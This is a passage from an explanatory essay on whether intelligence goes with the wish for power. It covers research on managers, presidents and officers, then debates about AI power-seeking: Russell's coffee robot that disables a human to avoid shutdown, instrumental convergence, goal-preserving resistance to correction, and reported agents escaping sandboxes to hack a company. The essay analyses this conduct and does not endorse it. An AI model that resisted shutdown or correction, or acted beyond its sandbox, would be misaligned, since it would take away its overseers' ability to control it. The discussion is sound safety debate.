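- They used all 379 managers, with a statistical method that allows for missing test scores. Six of the ten good styles then showed a significant bend.

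The two overall scores are the most useful of these checks. Ratings of the separate styles came from the same colleagues and correlated strongly with one another, so the eight significant curves are not independent confirmations. The bend in both overall scores is better evidence that the result does not depend on which styles were picked, but these scores still come from the same 171 managers.

The equation may also have been too flexible. It had 39 terms, most of them for countries, and was fitted to 171 people. The researchers calculated that an equation of that size would explain about 23 percent of the differences in random ratings, while theirs explained 55 percent on average. They also predicted each manager's ratings from an equation fitted to the other 170. The predictions were off by 0.33 points on average, compared with 0.37 when the equation left out intelligence.

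That improvement is less impressive than it looks. The standard deviation of the ratings was only about 0.41 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who guessed the average rating for every manager would also be off by about 0.33 points. The version without intelligence did worse than this guess, which suggests its many controls were fitting noise. Since the comparison removed intelligence entirely, it can't show whether ratings fall at high intelligence scores or merely level off.

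All of these checks used a squared term, so none of them tests whether a parabola is the right shape. They make it more likely that the relation between intelligence and ratings is curved, but they don't show whether ratings rise, level off or fall above an IQ of 120.

The explanation for the bend is also untested. Simonton's theory is about listeners who can't follow a clever leader, but nobody asked the colleagues whether they understood their manager. If comprehension were the main problem, we might expect the clearest bend for inspirational motivation, which depends heavily on how a leader talks to people, but it had the weakest bend of the eight styles. The differences between styles could be due to chance, so this is only a small point against the theory. Antonakis and colleagues wanted larger and more varied samples before anyone drew definite conclusions about the curve or its peak.

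### Do other advantages of intelligence run out?

The idea that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120 was popular before the study of managers. Malcolm Gladwell wrote in his bestseller *Outliers* (2008) that additional IQ points beyond roughly that level don't seem to bring any measurable real-world advantage. He was describing a plateau in success generally, while Antonakis and colleagues found that one kind of rating fell at high IQs. They called his argument naive as applied to leadership because he ignored the difference between how people perceive leaders and what leaders achieve.

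Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested the broader idea that ability can be too high in 2021, using data on 48,558 people from long-running studies in the United States and Britain. They compared ability in youth with later outcomes in education, work, health and social life. Where ability was related to an outcome, the relation was almost always close to a straight line. Allowing for a curve explained, on average, only another 0.1 percent of the differences between people, and they found no level beyond which higher ability became a disadvantage. The organization Clearer Thinking separately compared people with low, average and high IQs and found mostly the same pattern, except in its score for being a good employee.

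In a sample of that size, a bend in the curve like the one among the managers would have been obvious. But the two findings are compatible, because a bright person's salary or health doesn't depend directly on whether half a dozen subordinates find her inspiring. The large study makes it unlikely that very high intelligence is a general handicap, but it could still be a handicap in winning over a group.

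The brightest Swedish men were over-represented among the heads of large companies, so they were not too clever to reach the top. Antonakis and colleagues expected something like this. They thought the best IQ for chief executives would be much higher than for middle managers, because a chief executive's job involves more strategy and less support for individual people. They suggested there might be no peak at all for chief executives.

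### Presidents and kings

Antonakis and colleagues also cite the link between presidents' estimated intelligence and their rated greatness as evidence that high intelligence helps leaders perform well, whatever others think of them at the time. But the correlation of 0.55 seems to be with something broader than IQ.

*Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* (Simonton, 2006) explains where the estimates of presidents' IQs come from. In 1926, the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 historical figures from records of their childhood and youth, comparing the age at which they reached various accomplishments with the usual age. Only eight of the 301 were presidents. Simonton estimated the IQs of the other 34 presidents statistically, using biographers' answers to a personality questionnaire and a measure called Intellectual Brilliance.

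To measure Intellectual Brilliance, one team took descriptions of the presidents' personalities from biographies and removed all identifying details. A second team then judged which adjectives fitted each anonymous person. This reduces the risk that the judges rated Lincoln as brilliant because they knew he was Lincoln, although the biographers knew whom they were describing. Of the measure's dozen adjectives, those for having wide interests and being artistic get the most weight, and "intelligent" gets only a middling weight.

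*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports that this broad measure correlates at 0.56 with experts' ratings of presidents, while the IQ estimates correlate at only 0.31 to 0.34. John Quincy Adams has the highest estimated IQ, between 165 and 175, but experts usually rate him only slightly above average. Thomas Jefferson has a lower estimated IQ but a far higher score for brilliance, and he ranks in the top four. Simonton concludes that nobody should choose heads of state by their supposed IQs.

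Experts' ratings are also an indirect measure of results. In an experiment that Simonton describes in his catalog, students rated anonymous presidents from a few facts, such as their years in office, wars, scandals and intelligence. The students' ratings closely matched the historians'. Historians may therefore judge greatness partly by how well a president fits their idea of a leader, as implicit leadership theory would predict. There are also too few presidents, about 40, to look for a level of intelligence above which ratings fall.

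Voters seem less impressed by intelligence than historians are. Antonakis and colleagues report that the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Simonton found a different pattern among 342 European kings, queens and other hereditary rulers, who didn't need to win votes. Their fame followed a J-shaped curve, rising most steeply among the most intelligent. Fame doesn't show that they governed well, but the contrast fits the idea that being very clever hurts a leader most when others have to approve.

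### Ratings, results and the wish for power

Every outcome in the study of managers came from a colleague's questionnaire, including the additional scores for the leader's effectiveness and for satisfaction with the leader, which both peaked at an IQ of 119. Nobody compared the managers' sales, costs or finished projects. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that a very intelligent leader may be effective even if colleagues don't see it. A company that promotes people based on such ratings could pass over some who would get better results.

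The study also didn't measure whether the managers wanted power. Two managers with an IQ of 140 and the same mediocre ratings would sit at the same point on the curve, even if one applied for every promotion and the other hoped never to be asked to run the department.

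## Does ability or the wish to lead bring people to power?

Ability and the wish to lead probably both help people gain power. In the few studies that measured intelligence alongside motivation or personality, motivation or personality usually predicted advancement and performance better than intelligence tests did. But these studies tested people whom an organisation had already selected, partly for ability, which makes intelligence look less important than it is. The motivation they measured was also rarely a desire for power.

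A 2002 meta-analysis by Timothy Judge and co-authors found a correlation of 0.31 between extraversion and leadership, higher than the 0.21 that Judge and a different set of colleagues found for intelligence. Berson and Luria (2013), in *How do leadership motives affect informal and formal leadership emergence?*, point out that two parts of extraversion, dominance and sociability, were more strongly correlated with leadership than extraversion as a whole. According to DeRue and colleagues, the correlation for extraversion drops to 0.24 when the outcome is only how well leaders perform, which is barely above the figure for intelligence.

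The comparison is slightly biased in favor of personality. Dominance questionnaires include questions about whether people take charge, and someone who already runs a department has good reason to answer yes. Intelligence tests have no such questions.

### The leadership motive pattern

David McClelland thought that the stories people tell about pictures would better predict who rises. *Power is the great motivator* (McClelland, 2003), which he first published with David Burnham in 1976, argues that a strong need for achievement doesn't make someone a good manager. People with that need want to do things themselves and get quick, concrete feedback, while a manager has to get things done through other people. He thought good managers want influence and keep that wish under control.

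With Richard Boyatzis, he tested this idea in 1982 on more than 200 managers at the American telephone company AT&T. They looked for the "leadership motive pattern", which combines a fairly high power motive, a low motive for friendly contact (affiliation) and self-restraint. They measured restraint by counting how often the word "not" appeared in stories the managers had written when they joined the company. Eight and sixteen years after joining, managers with the pattern had generally risen further than the others, but only in non-technical jobs. Among managers with engineering responsibilities, none of the motives predicted success.

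The stories were written before the promotions, so promotion can't have caused the power imagery in them. This is an advantage over most of the studies below. But the pattern combines three scores, so the result doesn't show that the power motive alone would have predicted promotion.

Cornelius and Lane (1984), in *The power motive and managerial success*, looked for the same pattern in a company that taught second languages at 23 centers. All 21 center managers and 18 curriculum directors wrote stories. Managers with the pattern worked at the more important centers, but their administrative performance was no better and their subordinates' morale was no higher. First-line supervisors with a stronger affiliation motive tended to perform better and have subordinates with more favorable attitudes, although the pattern requires that motive to be low.

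Cornelius and Lane suggested that the wish to influence people may not matter much where the staff are professionals, and AT&T's engineers fit that explanation. Cornelius and Lane also studied only 39 people, and a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.30 between the pattern and performance more than half the time. The small sample is a less likely explanation for the link between the pattern and running an important center, but that link could run in either direction, since running the company's flagship might make a manager think more about influence.

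Later research has increasingly found that a concern for friendly relations helps leaders, so the low affiliation motive is probably the least secure part of the pattern. The evidence for the power motive has held up better. In *The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership*, Friederichs, Waldenmeier and Baumann cite studies that link it to career progress and to promotion into upper management. They also studied how 383 executives act on the motive, using the Operant Motive Test to distinguish answers about helping and guiding people from answers about, for example, berating a subordinate. Executives who were better at managing their own emotions gave more answers about helping and guiding. Because all 383 were already leaders, the study can't show whether helpful or domineering people are more likely to become leaders.

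### Power imagery in presidents' speeches

David Winter and his student Richard Donley scored the inaugural addresses of twelve American presidents for power imagery. According to TIME, Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy scored highest, with 8.3 power images per thousand words, and Herbert Hoover scored 3. Richard Nixon's phrase "the greatest honor history can bestow" counted as a power image, presumably because the scoring rules cover concern with reputation.

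Winter later scored every president's first inaugural address. *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?* (Winter, 2011) reports how the scores correlate with what happened in office. The last column shows how closely a president's mix of motives matched that of American society at the time.

| Outcome | Power motive | Achievement motive | Match with society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatness, as rated by historians | 0.41 | 0.08 | -0.38 |
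| "Great decisions" | 0.49 | 0.07 | -0.28 |
| The country entered a war | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Share of the popular vote | -0.04 | -0.04 | 0.64 |

Historians tended to rate presidents with a stronger power motive higher. These presidents were also more likely to go to war, but they did not tend to win more votes. Presidents whose motives resembled the public's did better in elections, though historians rated them lower. So if the power motive helps people become president, it probably does so by making them run and keep running.

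The vote shares come only from men who won, which could hide a link. Winter's scores for the 2008 campaign include losers. Seven candidates, including Mitt Romney and Dennis Kucinich, scored exceptionally high when they announced they were running, averaging about 15 power images per thousand words. None of the seven won a nomination. Barack Obama, who won the election, had about 11, slightly below the average for the 22 major candidates. A very high score therefore didn't guarantee success, though one election is not much evidence of a wider pattern.

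Experts' ratings of presidents correlate more strongly with Simonton's measure of intellectual brilliance (0.56) than with the power motive. This is weak evidence that ability matters more, because both measures are indirect and both correlations concern presidents' reputation in office, not how they got there. Simonton reports a higher correlation (0.67) between rated intelligence and rated leadership among European monarchs, but those raters knew whom they were judging.

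Speechwriters are an obvious problem for Winter's method. Obama's chief speechwriter, Jon Favreau, drafted his inaugural address. Winter replies that Obama chose a writer who could put his thoughts into words, and that the draft went back and forth between them four or five times. That is fair, but a president and his writer also choose words to suit an audience. In a letter to the journal Inference, Winter stresses that trained scorers count images, not words, and can easily reach 90 percent agreement. Yet he attributes John McCain's very high score in 2008, about 17 images per thousand words, largely to McCain's repeated use of "fight". Even perfect agreement on how often a candidate promises to fight would not show whether he enjoys power.

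### Studies that measured ability and motivation together

Young and Dulewicz (2024), in *General intelligence, personality traits, and motivation as predictors of performance*, surveyed all 381 senior officers in the Royal Navy, and 80 percent responded. They took an intelligence test and filled in questionnaires on personality and motivation. The researchers took the officers' performance, potential and rate of promotion from the Navy's appraisal system. Motivation predicted all three better than intelligence or personality did.

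Researchers rarely get data on people this senior, and the high response rate makes it unlikely that only the keenest took part. But "motivation" here is broader than a wish for power. Mike Young names achievement, drive and resilience as the motives that distinguished officers who rose faster, in *Anchoring Talent Decisions in Science*, a post on the website of SHL, the company that sells the tests. An officer who loves doing difficult things well could score high on all of these without caring whether she commands anyone.

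At the US Army's Officer Candidate School, researchers followed 1,232 candidates and measured their general mental ability, personality, motivation to lead and confidence in their own leadership. Personality best predicted how well candidates led during the course and how much potential their peers saw in them. It seems to matter partly because it affects how much candidates want to lead and how confident they are in their leadership. Ability correlated only 0.09 with leadership performance.

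Berson and Luria tested 215 candidates for an elite military unit to see whether ability and motivation work together. They took the different ratings from separate sources. Candidates with a stronger motivation to lead cooperated more with their teammates and more often emerged as leaders of their peers. The effect of motivation on teamwork depended on a candidate's ability, and teamwork in turn helped explain who emerged as a leader. Among 60 candidates who got into the unit, motivation to lead also predicted who later held formal leadership roles.

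If ability and motivation interact, there may be no general answer to which matters more. An old idea in work psychology is that their effects multiply. If so, more ability wouldn't help a recruit who has no wish to lead, and more motivation would do little for one with very low ability. The trait that looked more important in a study would then be the one its participants were short of.

In civilian work, Bergner found that adding personality and vocational interests to ability improved predictions of people's intention to lead, their rank and their success. Vocational interests are the kinds of work people like, so they too are only loosely related to wanting power.

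### Why studies of people already in power mislead

Suppose an organisation promotes people only for ability and ambition, weighted equally, and the two are unrelated in the population. It adds up each person's two scores, measured in standard deviations from the average, and promotes the top tenth. The total needed is about 1.8, so no one who is low on both is promoted. Someone whose ability is 2 standard deviations above average is promoted even with slightly below-average ambition, while someone of average ability needs ambition 1.8 standard deviations above average.

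Among the people promoted, then, lower ability tends to go with higher ambition. To find out how strongly, let A be ability and M ambition, and define two new scores:

S = (A + M) / √2 and D = (A − M) / √2

S is the total on which the organisation selects, rescaled, and D is the difference between the traits. In the population, both have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and they are unrelated. Selecting the top tenth on S reduces the variance of S to about 0.17 and leaves the variance of D at 1. Since A = (S + D) / √2 and M = (S − D) / √2, the correlation between ability and ambition is:

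r = (variance of S − variance of D) / (variance of S + variance of D) = (0.17 − 1) / (0.17 + 1) ≈ -0.71

Among the promoted people, ability and ambition are strongly negatively correlated, although the two traits are unrelated in the population and promotion changed neither. Someone who met only the promoted people might conclude that clever people don't want power, and would miss that the promoted average about 1.2 standard deviations above the population mean on both traits.

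Real promotions also depend on luck, health, looks, contacts and much else, which makes this effect far weaker. If each trait has a correlation of c with the overall tendency to get promoted, and the organisation still takes the top tenth, the correlation among those promoted is about −0.83c² / (1 − 0.83c²):

| Correlation of each trait with getting promoted | Correlation between the traits among the promoted |
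|---|---|
| 0.71 (nothing else counts) | -0.71 |
| 0.50 | -0.26 |
| 0.30 | -0.08 |

The last row is closest to what research on leadership has found, so selection of this kind could make ambitious politicians seem a little less clever than unambitious ones, but it can't create a striking contrast. People misjudge politicians more by comparing them only with one another, or with the cleverest people they know. The average Swedish member of parliament is well above the average Swede in ability, but watching parliament wouldn't show this because it only allows comparisons between members.

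Selection on ability alone can bias a study like the Royal Navy one more seriously. Suppose ability and motivation each had a correlation of 0.30 with advancement among all applicants, and the Navy had accepted only the top half on an ability test. Among the officers, the correlation would fall to 0.19 for ability and rise slightly, to 0.31, for motivation. Motivation would seem to matter much more than ability, although the two had contributed equally. The senior officers in Young and Dulewicz's study had been selected many times since they joined, on qualities that include ability.

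Young suggests that leaders need a certain amount of intelligence and that having more makes little difference. The Navy data don't rule this out, but they can't confirm it, because they include no one who fell below that threshold and went on to lead anyway.

The officer candidates show roughly how large the distortion can be. Their scores on the Army's ability test had a standard deviation of 13.45, compared with 17.62 for American college graduates, and correcting for that difference raises the correlation between ability and leadership performance from 0.09 to 0.12. But college graduates are also a selected group. Scores on this test are percentiles, so their standard deviation among all young Americans is about 29. Correcting to that figure gives a correlation of roughly 0.19, close to Judge and colleagues' 0.21. The correction formula isn't accurate for percentiles or for so large a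 correction, and the correlation for personality might also rise if the Army had taken candidates of every temperament. Still, 0.09 plainly underestimates how much ability matters in the population.

McClelland (1998), in *Identifying competencies with behavioral event interviews*, drew the stronger conclusion from data of this sort that success among high-level executives is seldom related to test scores. He also cited a study at an excellent liberal arts college, where students' admissions test scores had no relation, or a negative one, to later success in law, medicine, business and teaching. We might expect a negative relation if the college admitted some students for their scores and others for their energy or determination, and energy and determination mattered more later on. The test score of a randomly chosen 18-year-old could still help predict a career.

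Sometimes only people who score high enough on ability are rated for leadership. *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* used ratings of suitability for military command, which were given only to people with an ability score of five or higher. Those ratings therefore can't show whether less able people would have made worse commanders.

### Does holding power change people?

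Holding power could make people want it, so finding ambitious people at the top doesn't show that ambition got them there. The Navy study has this problem because its officers answered the questionnaires after most of the promotions that the answers were meant to predict. An officer who has risen quickly may become more driven as a result, and one who has been passed over twice may stop trying. This is less of a concern for ability, since the Swedish and British studies tested people before they had held any leadership job.

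Politicians' power scores change during their careers, but not in a consistent direction. The University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007) describes Winter's analysis of the two main candidates in the 1996 presidential election. Bill Clinton's speeches had put more emphasis on power since 1994, when he was already president. Bob Dole's had put less emphasis on it since the mid-1980s, about when he became leader of the Senate Republicans. If high office generally increased the desire for power, Dole's score should have gone up.

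Obama's power imagery rose from about 9 images per thousand words when he accepted the nomination to about 14 at his inauguration. Winter thinks Obama's motives may have changed once he had won. He also suggests that Obama's team may have played down power before the election because many white voters might have felt threatened by a Black candidate who talked about it. The speeches alone can't show which explanation is right.

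Events can also change the scores within days. Winter's slides *War Motives* compare messages between governments early and late in two crises by subtracting the affiliation score from the power score. In July 1914, the difference rose from about -8 to 3 for Britain and Germany combined, before war broke out. During the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully, it fell from about 11 to -11 for the United States and the Soviet Union. The leaders held the same offices throughout, so the changes must reflect the situation or their tactics. A single speech is therefore a doubtful measure of a politician's lasting motives.

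Experiments on how power changes thinking have often failed to replicate. In 2006, Adam Galinsky, Ena Inesi and their colleagues asked some people to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a letter E on their forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 percent drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. When about 20 universities repeated the experiment for Many Labs 3, a project published in 2016, they found no such difference.

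Another well-known result mostly failed to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues had 42 people hold either expansive or cramped postures for two minutes, and reported that the two groups then differed in testosterone and willingness to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated this with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect, although people in the expansive postures reported feeling more powerful.

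These failures don't show that years in office leave people unchanged, because remembering a moment of power or standing with hands on hips is very little like running a ministry. The experiments on autonomy are more relevant to what people want, and they found that people who gained control over their own lives wanted power less. To find out whether office has the same effect, researchers would have to measure the power motive before and after promotion and compare people promoted with equally ambitious colleagues who narrowly missed out.

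## What has been argued about AI from human intelligence and ambition?

LeCun and Zador's remark about who seeks power is a small part of their case against an AI takeover. Their main argument is about where goals come from, and it could be sound even if all political leaders were highly intelligent. Many writers who fear a takeover accept the argument's first step but disagree about what follows from it.

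### Intelligence as a means

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns and claws, which can help an animal get its way but don't make it want to rule. In their account, natural selection supplied goals such as survival separately, as instincts. Humans descend from often violent primates among whom clever individuals could rise in rank and leave more offspring, so we are used to seeing intelligence and ambition together. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't evolve, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

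The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He joked that women are one highly intelligent form of life that evolved without the urge to conquer. His point that intelligence doesn't force anyone to become a conqueror is fair, but plenty of women want power. In Project Talent, girls' reported leadership rose with ability much as boys' did.

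Philosophers call this separation of intelligence from goals the orthogonality thesis, a name that comes from Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it roughly as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. LeCun and Pinker therefore share a premise with the people they are arguing against. They find it reassuring that intelligence alone won't make a machine want to rule, while Bostrom is alarmed that it won't make a machine care about people either.

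LeCun and Zador infer that AI has no drive to survive from the fact that it did not evolve. Alexander Turner, a researcher who was then trying to prove theorems about power-seeking, pointed out that this doesn't follow. Evolution need not be the only source of such a drive. Training could also produce one, since it strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and today's language models learn from text written by people who already have the drive.

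### Elephants and orangutans

LeCun and Zador suggest that we would see no natural link between intelligence and dominance if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. They write that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, and that female orangutans don't seek dominance.

Field research supports them on the hierarchy. In 2017, Shermin de Silva, Volker Schmid and George Wittemyer compared wild female Asian elephants in Sri Lanka with African savanna elephants in Kenya. The African females had a hierarchy in which older animals dominated younger ones. Among the Asian females, contests were rare and often had inconsistent winners. But "tightly cooperative" describes the African families better, because Asian females form looser groups that often split up and re-form.

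Two species of elephant, both intelligent and long-lived, differ a good deal in how much they dominate one another, which is evidence for LeCun and Zador's view that intelligence alone doesn't produce dominance. The likely explanation is less favorable to that view. The Sri Lankan elephants had more plentiful food and a steadier climate, so the researchers had expected less competition among them. If that is why contests were rare, elephants fight over rank more where rank gets them something. But a comparison of two populations can't rule out inherited differences in temperament.

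Orangutans are a weaker example. LeCun and Zador acknowledge that males fight over females. Females usually leave one another alone, but in 2016 Anna Marzec and colleagues described a young Bornean female who attacked an older one with a male's help. The older female died of her injuries. Nobody thinks this single case is typical.

LeCun later used orangutans to argue that any desire for power as a means must be weak, because otherwise these animals would dominate each other. But an orangutan spends most of its time alone, looking for scattered fruit, and dominating a neighbor would rarely get it more food. An animal that wanted power purely as a means would leave its neighbors alone too, so the example doesn't show whether the desire is weak or power is just of little use to orangutans. Better evidence would be an animal that had a lot to gain from power, was clever enough to see this, and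 still took no interest.

LeCun and Zador conclude from their animal examples that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In people, at least, the hormone findings on the power motive reversed in a larger study.

### Russell's coffee robot

Even if LeCun and Zador are right that no machine will want power for its own sake, a machine might still seek power as a means, like the mother who ran for the school board to get a road crossing. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that some means are useful for almost any goal. One is staying in operation, since a machine can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. Others are acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing its goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the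 Turing Award with LeCun, still makes the argument. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody uses it maliciously.

The best-known version is by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He put it to LeCun on Facebook in September 2019, under a link to the *Scientific American* article. A reader preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

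Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human switches the robot off with probability p. The robot earns 1 − p on average if it walks straight to the coffee machine and 1 if it presses the button first, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. As Russell stressed, this calculation includes no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution, because other people might retaliate or might have built robots to protect humans. If q is the probability that someone stops the robot because it pressed the button, then pressing earns 1 − q in the toy model, so the robot should press only if q is smaller than p. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that we are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch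 off.

Russell had proved that an agent with no liking for power can still have a reason to attack someone. Zador's objection is about whether real robots would often have such a reason, which Russell hadn't proved.

LeCun's main answer was that designers would add a safeguard to the objective. Suppose the robot loses c points for disabling a person, and let V be the value of its task. It gains pV on average by removing the risk of shutdown, so it should press the button only if pV is larger than c. Here is what happens with invented numbers, if the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent and the penalty is half a point:

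| Value of the task (V) | Average gain from disabling the human (pV) | Penalty (c) | What earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a coffee) | 0.01 | 0.5 | Leaving the human alone |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Leaving the human alone |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.5 | Disabling the human |

A penalty that is large enough when a robot's task is to get coffee can be too small when the task matters more. The designers could make the penalty enormous, but they would still have to specify what it applies to. A robot heavily penalized for disabling people might lock the kitchen door instead. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the thread, thought there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective.

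Whether the robot presses the button also depends on its ability. A robot that can't work out what the button does will go straight to the coffee machine, while a more capable robot with the same objective will press the button. Neither likes power, so both would score zero on a questionnaire about enjoying influence. An even more capable robot might find a route so quick that nobody has time to switch it off, and then it would have no use for the button. More ability can therefore lead to more power-seeking or less, depending on what other options it opens up.

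### Could designers train the desire away?

LeCun gave several reasons in the thread for thinking that safeguards would work. He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that engineers could add new terms to its objective if it misbehaved. Part of the objective should also be trainable, he said, so that the people in charge could teach a machine to behave without reprogramming it. Parents and lawmakers have shaped human objectives for thousands of years, and he expected machines' objectives to be much easier to shape because engineers can change them directly. If everything else failed, people could build a second machine solely to stop the first. He expected the second machine to win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

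The point about delivered coffee is correct, but it doesn't apply to an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example that another participant, Elliot Olds, had already raised. That goal is never finished, so a machine pursuing it would always have a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun compared the machine built to stop other machines to a police force with authority only over AI systems, but a police force can also go wrong, and this machine would need a sound objective of its own.

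As an example of adding new terms to an objective, LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that clever people had therefore given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only the "extremely stupid" would do. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, worried about the time between a mistake and its correction. He argued that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves people less time to react.

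The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that objectives must therefore be open to correction. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective nobody could modify. Bostrom's argument against LeCun's position is strongest on this point. An agent whose goal is to maximize clicks will get fewer clicks if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist correction, which is LeCun's main safeguard.

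In 2019 LeCun could also reply that the question was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous. That reply is out of date because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini that such agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He said many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

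If LeCun is right about the cause, these agents broke into another company without any urge to dominate it. That is compatible with both Russell's argument and everything LeCun has said about intelligence and dominance, but it counts against LeCun's confidence in designers. The incidents may well have been "totally preventable", as he says, but his case in 2019 depended on nobody being foolish enough to build powerful machines without proper safeguards. He now says that leading companies did something close to that.

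Turner thought both sides in the Facebook thread were confused. He granted LeCun and Zador one good point, that people choose an AI's objective and it isn't obvious why that objective should reward power-seeking. But he thought both sides should have asked how probable it is, in a particular environment and across a range of objectives the agent might have, that seeking power is the best policy or that training will produce such behavior. That question is much harder than whether a coffee robot could have a reason to attack someone.

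Turner later criticized both sides, and himself, for assuming that the reward programmers specify becomes the system's goal. During training, a reward only adjusts the system's inner workings slightly, making some behavior more likely next time. A robot that earned points for coffee might end up pursuing coffee, pursuing approval, or following habits that don't amount to a goal. So Russell can't assume that getting coffee will be the robot's only goal, and LeCun can't assume that a machine trained on an objective with safeguards will end up with those safeguards.

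### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who worry about power-seeking AI often conflate several claims. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks most of them support only the weakest.

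Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals could be similarly restrained. It wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned with human values to be safe. He imagines a system that is misaligned but harmless because it only slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea.

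Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will misunderstand instructions as badly as the robots in these stories. Russell once imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumors so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is fair evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what they would do, since people can explain why an act is wrong and still do it.

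Turner tried to make the argument rigorous by proving theorems about which choices are best for most possible rewards. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and later choose between the kitchen and the garden. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in an unknown order. Being off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the robot does better by staying on. If it could choose among nine places instead of two, staying on would be better in nine cases out of ten. In this sense, most goals favor keeping one's options open.

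Thorstad objects that such results depend on how we count the states. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the robot can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the same reasoning implies that most robots would go there and stay. Designers could then make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, which seems too easy. We could instead reply, as Thorstad is inclined to, that a sensible robot would see all those states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what robots would do.

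Thorstad also questions why we should care what most possible goals would favor. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but he would rob her if we swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. This doesn't make him any more likely to become one, because his values weren't set by shuffling, and training doesn't set an AI's values that way either.

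This is a good answer to anyone who treats an AI's goals as random. But it works only to the extent that training reliably produces decent values, which Russell and LeCun were already debating. Thorstad shows that the theorems can't settle that debate in Russell's favor.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems and makes fewer assumptions than Turner did. He represents an agent's options as gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of gambles. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose the position with more gambles. The agent loses nothing by having the extra gambles, and it might want one of them. The same reasoning applies to survival, because an agent that is still running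 could always do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it.

Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can always predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His example works for any number of outcomes, but this version uses four. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each. The table gives the average value of each position to two agents that rate every outcome as 0 or 1.

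| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the second wants the power to pursue a long shot. We can't say which position an agent would take without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but that it may be of little use for predicting their behavior.

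He makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. They face no such trade-off, because having that power is at least as good as any other position, whatever they want. Even so, they might not try to get it, because they could fail. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1, and would get 1 with absolute power and 0 if it tried and failed. If it expects 0.95 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If it expects only 0.20, a 21 percent chance is enough.

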